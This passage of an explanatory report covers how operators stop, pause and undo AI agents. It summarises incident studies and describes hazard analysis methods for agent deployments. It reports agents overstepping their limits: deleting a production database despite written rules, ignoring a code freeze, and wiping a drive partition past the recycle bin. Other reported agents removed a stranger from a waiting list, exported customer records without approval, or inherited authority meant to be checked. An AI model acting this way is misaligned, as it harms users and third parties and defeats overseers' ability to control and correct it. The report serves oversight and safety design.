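If she meant "cancel" and the agent only paused, it could resume the deletion when she later said "carry on" about something else. If she meant "pause" and the agent started an undo, it would make 40 more changes when she wanted it to make none.

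Whether "stop" means pause, cancel or undo, the agent's first step is to start no new actions. As with the payment service, the ambiguity does little harm if one action is safe under every meaning, and pausing usually is. A bare "stop" can therefore mean "pause", and the operator can choose the separate commands "cancel" or "undo" once nothing is in progress. Like status labels, each of these words should mean the same thing on every agent.

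### Why the chat is a poor place for a stop command

A language model reads the operator's message as part of the text in its context window. Training can teach it to give the operator's words more weight, but it still weighs them against everything else. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent can disregard.

An access control doesn't depend on what the agent has read or concluded. If a token doesn't allow deletion, the service refuses the command. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent later listed the safety rules it had broken, so it had written instructions, but the token allowed the deletion. Lemkin's freeze on changes at Replit was also only an instruction.

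A typed "stop" also works only if the agent reads and obeys it. The harness runs the agent's commands, so the harness, or the computer it runs on, can halt them even if the model ignores the message. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop her email agent. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa device began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

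These cases show that an operator may be unable to stop an agent through the channel she normally uses to direct it, and that she may discover this only in an emergency. They can't show how often typed stop commands fail, because nobody reports an incident when an agent stops as asked.

### Microsoft's position

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which proposes rules for how models behave and for the controls around them. Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft forbids models to try to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, but planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

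In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), called in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* for an "emergency brake". He wrote that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". He wants the controls to sit outside the model, and cites a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

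Nadella's approach gives stronger protection than the code's, because an external brake still works when a model misreads or ignores a command. But he doesn't define "pause", set a time limit or explain what should happen to commands the model has already sent. Shutting down the model would not have stopped the call to Railway. His separate demand that organisations control what a model can access is more relevant to that case, because a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion.

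### A separate channel and a useful acknowledgement

A stop button that works through the harness, without input from the model, eliminates the time spent typing a command and waiting for the agent to read it. It can also withdraw the agent's access to other services, which would block helpers and queued jobs that rely on the same credentials. The button has to be available wherever the operator gives instructions, including on a phone. The evidence for using one comes from incidents and from how the software works, not from trials comparing it with typed commands.

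The operator also needs to know what the stop button did. A reply of "Stopped" could mean that the agent has halted, that its helpers have halted too, or that every deletion has ended. In the example of the 100 folders, a better reply would be "The agent stopped at 02:14:08. 40 folders have been deleted and 59 have not been started. One deletion is still running at the storage service. The second agent has not replied."

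She now knows she has to contact the storage service and find another way to halt the second agent. The harness should compile this list, like other status reports, but only after halting whatever it can. An agent that doesn't reply belongs under "unknown", because its silence is ambiguous.

### Delays and recoverable deletion

A delay before an irreversible action gives the stop command time to arrive. With a 60-second delay, both operators in the table who were watching would have stopped the deletion before it began. The operator who looked back after a minute would have been nine seconds late with the delay alone. A delay long enough to cover a meal break would make the agent too slow for urgent work.

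A delay also helps only if someone sees the countdown. If an agent performs 30 deletions a night and announces a one-minute delay before each, it spends half an hour waiting, and its operator will probably learn to ignore the announcements, as she does routine approval requests. Like typed confirmations, delays are best kept for the few irreversible actions.

Recoverable deletion is better where it is possible. The service hides the data but keeps it for a set period, such as seven days, so the operator has a week to notice the mistake instead of nine seconds. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. But *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore it after Crane's post drew wide attention,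 and a company can't count on that kind of help.

An agent must not be able to skip the stage in which deleted data can still be recovered. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. A service can prevent this by not letting any credentials an agent holds authorize permanent deletion.

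Files kept in a recycle bin still fill the disk, so keeping deleted data doesn't give the on-call engineer the free space she asked for. She could move the files to other storage, if she has any, or permit permanent deletion only for files that the system can recreate, such as caches.

Some actions leave nothing to restore. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list to test what it could do. When its user asked it to undo the removal, the agent reported that it couldn't give the person their place back. An undo button would have worked only if the booking system had stored the person's place before removing them and kept it open for a while.

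### When stopping does harm

Stopping an operation halfway can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose an agent at a water-treatment plant is switching from pump 1 to pump 2. It has turned off pump 1 and will start pump 2 in five seconds. Stopping or even pausing the agent at that moment would leave the plant with neither pump running.

Designers can mark such steps as a group that the harness must complete or reverse before it halts, as databases already do with groups of changes. The acknowledgement could then read, "Stopping in about 5 seconds, after pump 2 starts." But the operator may have pressed the button because pump 2 is the danger, so she also needs a way to stop immediately. It makes sense to keep that control separate and label it with its consequence, such as "Stop now: no pump running".

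Stopping can also be too costly when the agent has replaced the people who used to do the work. In early 2018, an Australian telecommunications company introduced a bot to handle every network fault customers reported, according to *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (AI Incident Database, 2020), a copy of an article by someone who says he saw the events up close. The bot tried to fix each fault remotely. If that failed, it treated the fault as needing a visit and sent a technician. It passed a case to a human operator only if neither action seemed to apply.

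Within a few weeks, the company realised that the bot was sending far too many technicians. Some faults needed a person to connect the details, and a human operator would have made a different decision about those. According to the original account, the automation team knew what was wrong but couldn't switch the bot off, because the company had to send either all faults through it or none, and had already let go of the staff who could have handled them by hand. Wang and colleagues instead present this as a case in which the bot carried on despite attempts to stop it.

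The company repaired the bot while it was running, which took more than a year. The incident allegedly cost about $11 million. The database's entry, *Australian Telco's Incident Management Bot Excessively Sent Technicians in the Field*, lists only this one report and doesn't name the company, so the details are uncertain. The bot was also much simpler than today's agents because it only chose among three programmed actions.

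The company had no acceptable way to work without the bot, so a faster stop command would not have helped, but a narrower one might have. If staff could have switched off only the work orders, the bot could have kept fixing faults remotely while people decided which of the remaining faults needed a technician. The company would still have had to keep enough staff to make those decisions.

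## What recorded incidents show, and how to examine a deployment

The Australian bot case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues compared in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the source of several cases already described. They studied how interactions between people and agents fail, and how the failures change as agents do more on their own.

### How the researchers sorted the incidents

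They started from 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

Two of the researchers described what broke down in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with twelve failure modes. One incident can have several modes, and the counts for all twelve add up to 1,142.

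They also sorted incidents by how autonomous the agent was. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part in everything the agent contributed, and high if the agent led the work while the user only delegated, approved or observed. High-autonomy cases made up 34.8% of the total.

To check their consistency, the two independently coded the same 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, which is good. For the rarest modes, though, kappa is based on very few cases. If limited visibility was as common in the 139 incidents as in the whole set, only about eight of them involved it.

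Agreement between coders also can't correct a misleading source or settle conflicting accounts, such as those of the Australian bot.

### Five failures of information

Five of the modes mainly concern what people knew and when. The percentages below are shares of all incidents at that level of autonomy.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Total | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
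| Unclear provenance | People couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure, but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed intervention or handover | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
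| Limited visibility | People couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

The largest of the other seven modes, with 261 incidents, is an agent going beyond what its user asked for.

The same failure mode can look different at low and high autonomy. In a low-autonomy case of undetected failure, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed after publication. In a high-autonomy case, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote an access check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Readers of the Deloitte report could have looked up its references, but many people who used the applications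 never saw the code.

High-autonomy cases differ most from the others in timely intervention, where they account for 54 of the 60 incidents. In one, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, because a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

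### Why the counts are not rates

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common any of these failures are. The collections contain only failures that became public, so they over-represent severe harm, consumer products and incidents covered by the English-language press. Errors that a team catches internally rarely appear. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. If people had given agents nine times as many tasks at high autonomy as at low, 54 incidents at high autonomy and 6 at low would mean the same number of incidents per task.

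The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two collections. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which is some evidence that the list is reasonably complete.

A second collection shows how badly raw comparisons can mislead. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public records, including demonstrations by researchers as well as real accidents. Among cases where a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those with an approval step involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those with full autonomy. Approval looks very effective until one separates the records by how they became public:

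| Type of record | Harm with an approval step | Harm with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the approval-step records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm at any level of autonomy. Only two come from real use, and both involved harm. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that the figures can't show whether approval works.

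### Four safeguards and what they miss

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a team sets up an agent as well as on the model. As a result, they say, four common safeguards each miss some failures: less autonomy, approval steps, testing the model and a good track record. Incidents can support this argument because one failure disproves the claim that a safeguard always works. Measuring how much a safeguard helps requires comparing similar deployments with and without it.

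They argue against relying on less autonomy because all twelve modes occurred at both levels. They conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails, not whether it fails. That goes further than their data, since a mode can occur at both levels and still be much rarer at one. One of their own examples suggests that less autonomy helps. They point out that if OpenAI's Operator had only been able to report, it would have answered the request for cheap eggs with a list, possibly a wrong one, instead of spending $31.

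*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same tasks alone and with a language model playing a human partner. On 35 tasks that required authorisation, the share completed without an unauthorised action rose by an average of 26.9 percentage points with a partner. Some of that gain comes from the set-up, because an agent working alone had nobody to ask.

A more involved partner did not always help. In coding and research tasks with GPT-4.1, Wu and colleagues also tried a simulated partner who volunteered information. As a result, 27 tasks that had failed with the ordinary partner now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. The models are old, and a simulated partner doesn't get tired or distracted.

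The incidents show several ways **approval steps** can fail. An agent may skip the step or, as Wang and colleagues say of Amazon's Kiro, inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to control. The step may also be missing for the one operation that matters, or people may approve requests without reading them.

Approval can still stop overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different permission set-ups. Those whom the agent asked each time approved 40.3% of the requests that went too far and stopped the other 60% or so. They did far better than the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, which suggests that the catch rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the initial sample, letting people write their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points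 less overreach than asking each time, although only 16 people were in that group and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

The objection to **testing the model** is that many safety tests fix the user's role and check only whether the model behaved safely. They also often include an attacker, whereas many of the incidents began when an agent misread an ordinary request. The registry holds 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of them harmful, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test, include an attacker's instruction. But the objection doesn't apply to every test. Ji and colleagues found many failures when they tested agents on ambiguous instructions without an attacker. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model and task the same while varying the set-up, then asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. *HAS-Bench* already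 does part of this.

A good track record can make people less careful. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by contrast, recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

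Both positions are reasonable, but a record needs to be long to prove much. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ninety nights without a failure are therefore compatible with a true rate of one failure every thirty nights. The record was also made while an operator was checking the agent's requests. If the team stops those checks because the record is good, the record doesn't cover the new set-up.

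### What hazard analysis adds

A team that hasn't deployed its agent yet has no incidents of its own to study, but it can start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. One of the best-known methods, HAZOP, came from the process industries in the 1970s. Analysts take each quantity in a plant, such as flow, and combine it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong.

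In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applied the guide words to messages between people and robots. A message might never leave the sender, never arrive, arrive in part, come early or late, or go to the wrong receiver. For a robotic walker that helps patients stand up, 52 messages produced 676 possible deviations, and 85 of these led to a recommendation. The analysis took less than half a person-month for each of three robots. One recommendation was that the walker should regularly signal to the staff's control panel that it was working, with an alarm if the signal stopped. Otherwise, staff could take silence from a failed walker to mean the patient was fine.

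The analysis should also cover checks made by people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applied five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to a clinical robot's whole process, including the points where a person checks its work. This approach treats an approval as a step that can itself go wrong, so the analysis doesn't assume that approval makes every other step safe.

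Teams also need a realistic estimate of how often people fail. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, reports that process safety calculations typically assume an operator fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Anthropic's testers missed more than eight in ten of the planted commands. If an agent requests something dangerous once in 100 jobs, harm would occur once in 1,000 jobs at the first failure rate and about once in 116 at the second.

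Another method, STPA, treats accidents as failures of control and can find cases where every component works properly but the result is still unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that badly timed commands may be especially hard to deal with when an AI system is much faster than the person controlling it. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin extended STPA to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority within a team. When applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes of unsafe control that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

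*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes using a related version of the method on a course for drone operators in Norway. Operators switching roles sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or came from a peer. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, and they were unsure how long a task would stay in force. Observers on the course had already noticed coordination problems, so the example shows that the method can organise observations but does not show that it can predict them.

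Once a team has found a possible failure, it can trace the causes and consequences. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives an invented example in which an AI system recommends a landing order that the air traffic controller can't understand in time. She may start ignoring the system's advice, or accept it without understanding it. The cause may be unusual data, or a system that changes its recommendation whenever its input changes slightly, and simplifying the display would fix neither.

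These studies count the hazards an analysis finds, not the accidents it prevents. Guiochet also stresses that no single technique finds every hazard.

### Examining one deployment

In another invented case, Dana's security team wants an agent to deal with infected machines overnight. Restarting a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what an attacker did. The team therefore picks one critical message and follows it through the real software, using a test server that nobody needs. It gives the agent enough alerts to trigger compaction, which Summer Yue's small test inbox probably never did. At every point where software or a person shortens or rewords the message, the team saves the exact text:

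| Where | What the receiver gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's instruction | "Don't restart server 12 until forensics has copied its memory. You can cut it off from the network." | Nothing |
| Summary after compaction | "Server 12 infected. Forensics will copy memory. Network cut-off allowed." | The ban on restarting |
| Handover to a second agent | "Server 12 cut off. Memory copy pending." | The ban, and who is making the copy |
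| Approval request to the night analyst | "Restart server 12 to complete clean-up?" | Any mention of the memory |
| Morning report | "Server 12 cleaned and restarted." | Whether a copy exists |

A search for the word "memory" would pass the first three rows, so the team instead asks each receiver what it must not do, until when, who can lift the ban, and what it can do in the meantime. Each receiver answers using only the information it would have on a real night. The second agent replies that a copy is pending and that it knows of no restriction on restarting. An analyst who sees only the approval request can't answer any of the four questions.

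The team also tells the second agent to get server 12 working again and watches what it does, because an agent can state a rule correctly and still break it. The team repeats this test many times because an agent's behaviour varies. Even 60 runs without a forbidden restart would be compatible with an agent that makes one in up to 5% of runs, so the restart command itself should require a release from forensics.

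That release is a second critical message, and Guiochet's guide words help show how it can fail. If it never arrives, the server stays down. If it comes early, perhaps because the agent mistakes "copy started" for "copy finished", the evidence is lost. If it goes only to the first agent, the second agent may wait all night.

The team also records what each person saw and when. For approvals, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to decide, how often they reject or edit a request, and whether the screen showed the consequences. It also suggests planting test requests, as Anthropic did. For handovers, it recommends measuring how long the new person takes to acknowledge the handover and to gain competent control, what information they received, and what the agent did in the meantime. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice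 more autonomous than the team's policy states.

Wang and colleagues list other facts that the public collections leave out: the level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Dana's team can log most of these automatically.

Finally, the team changes the handover to include Dana's original sentence, and randomly assigns further test runs to the old version or the new one. This provides the comparison group that incident records lack. If the second agent restarts the server in 12 of 40 runs with the old handover and in 1 of 40 with the new one, the team has good evidence that the change helps on this task. The team will need to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the summary prompt or the approval screen.
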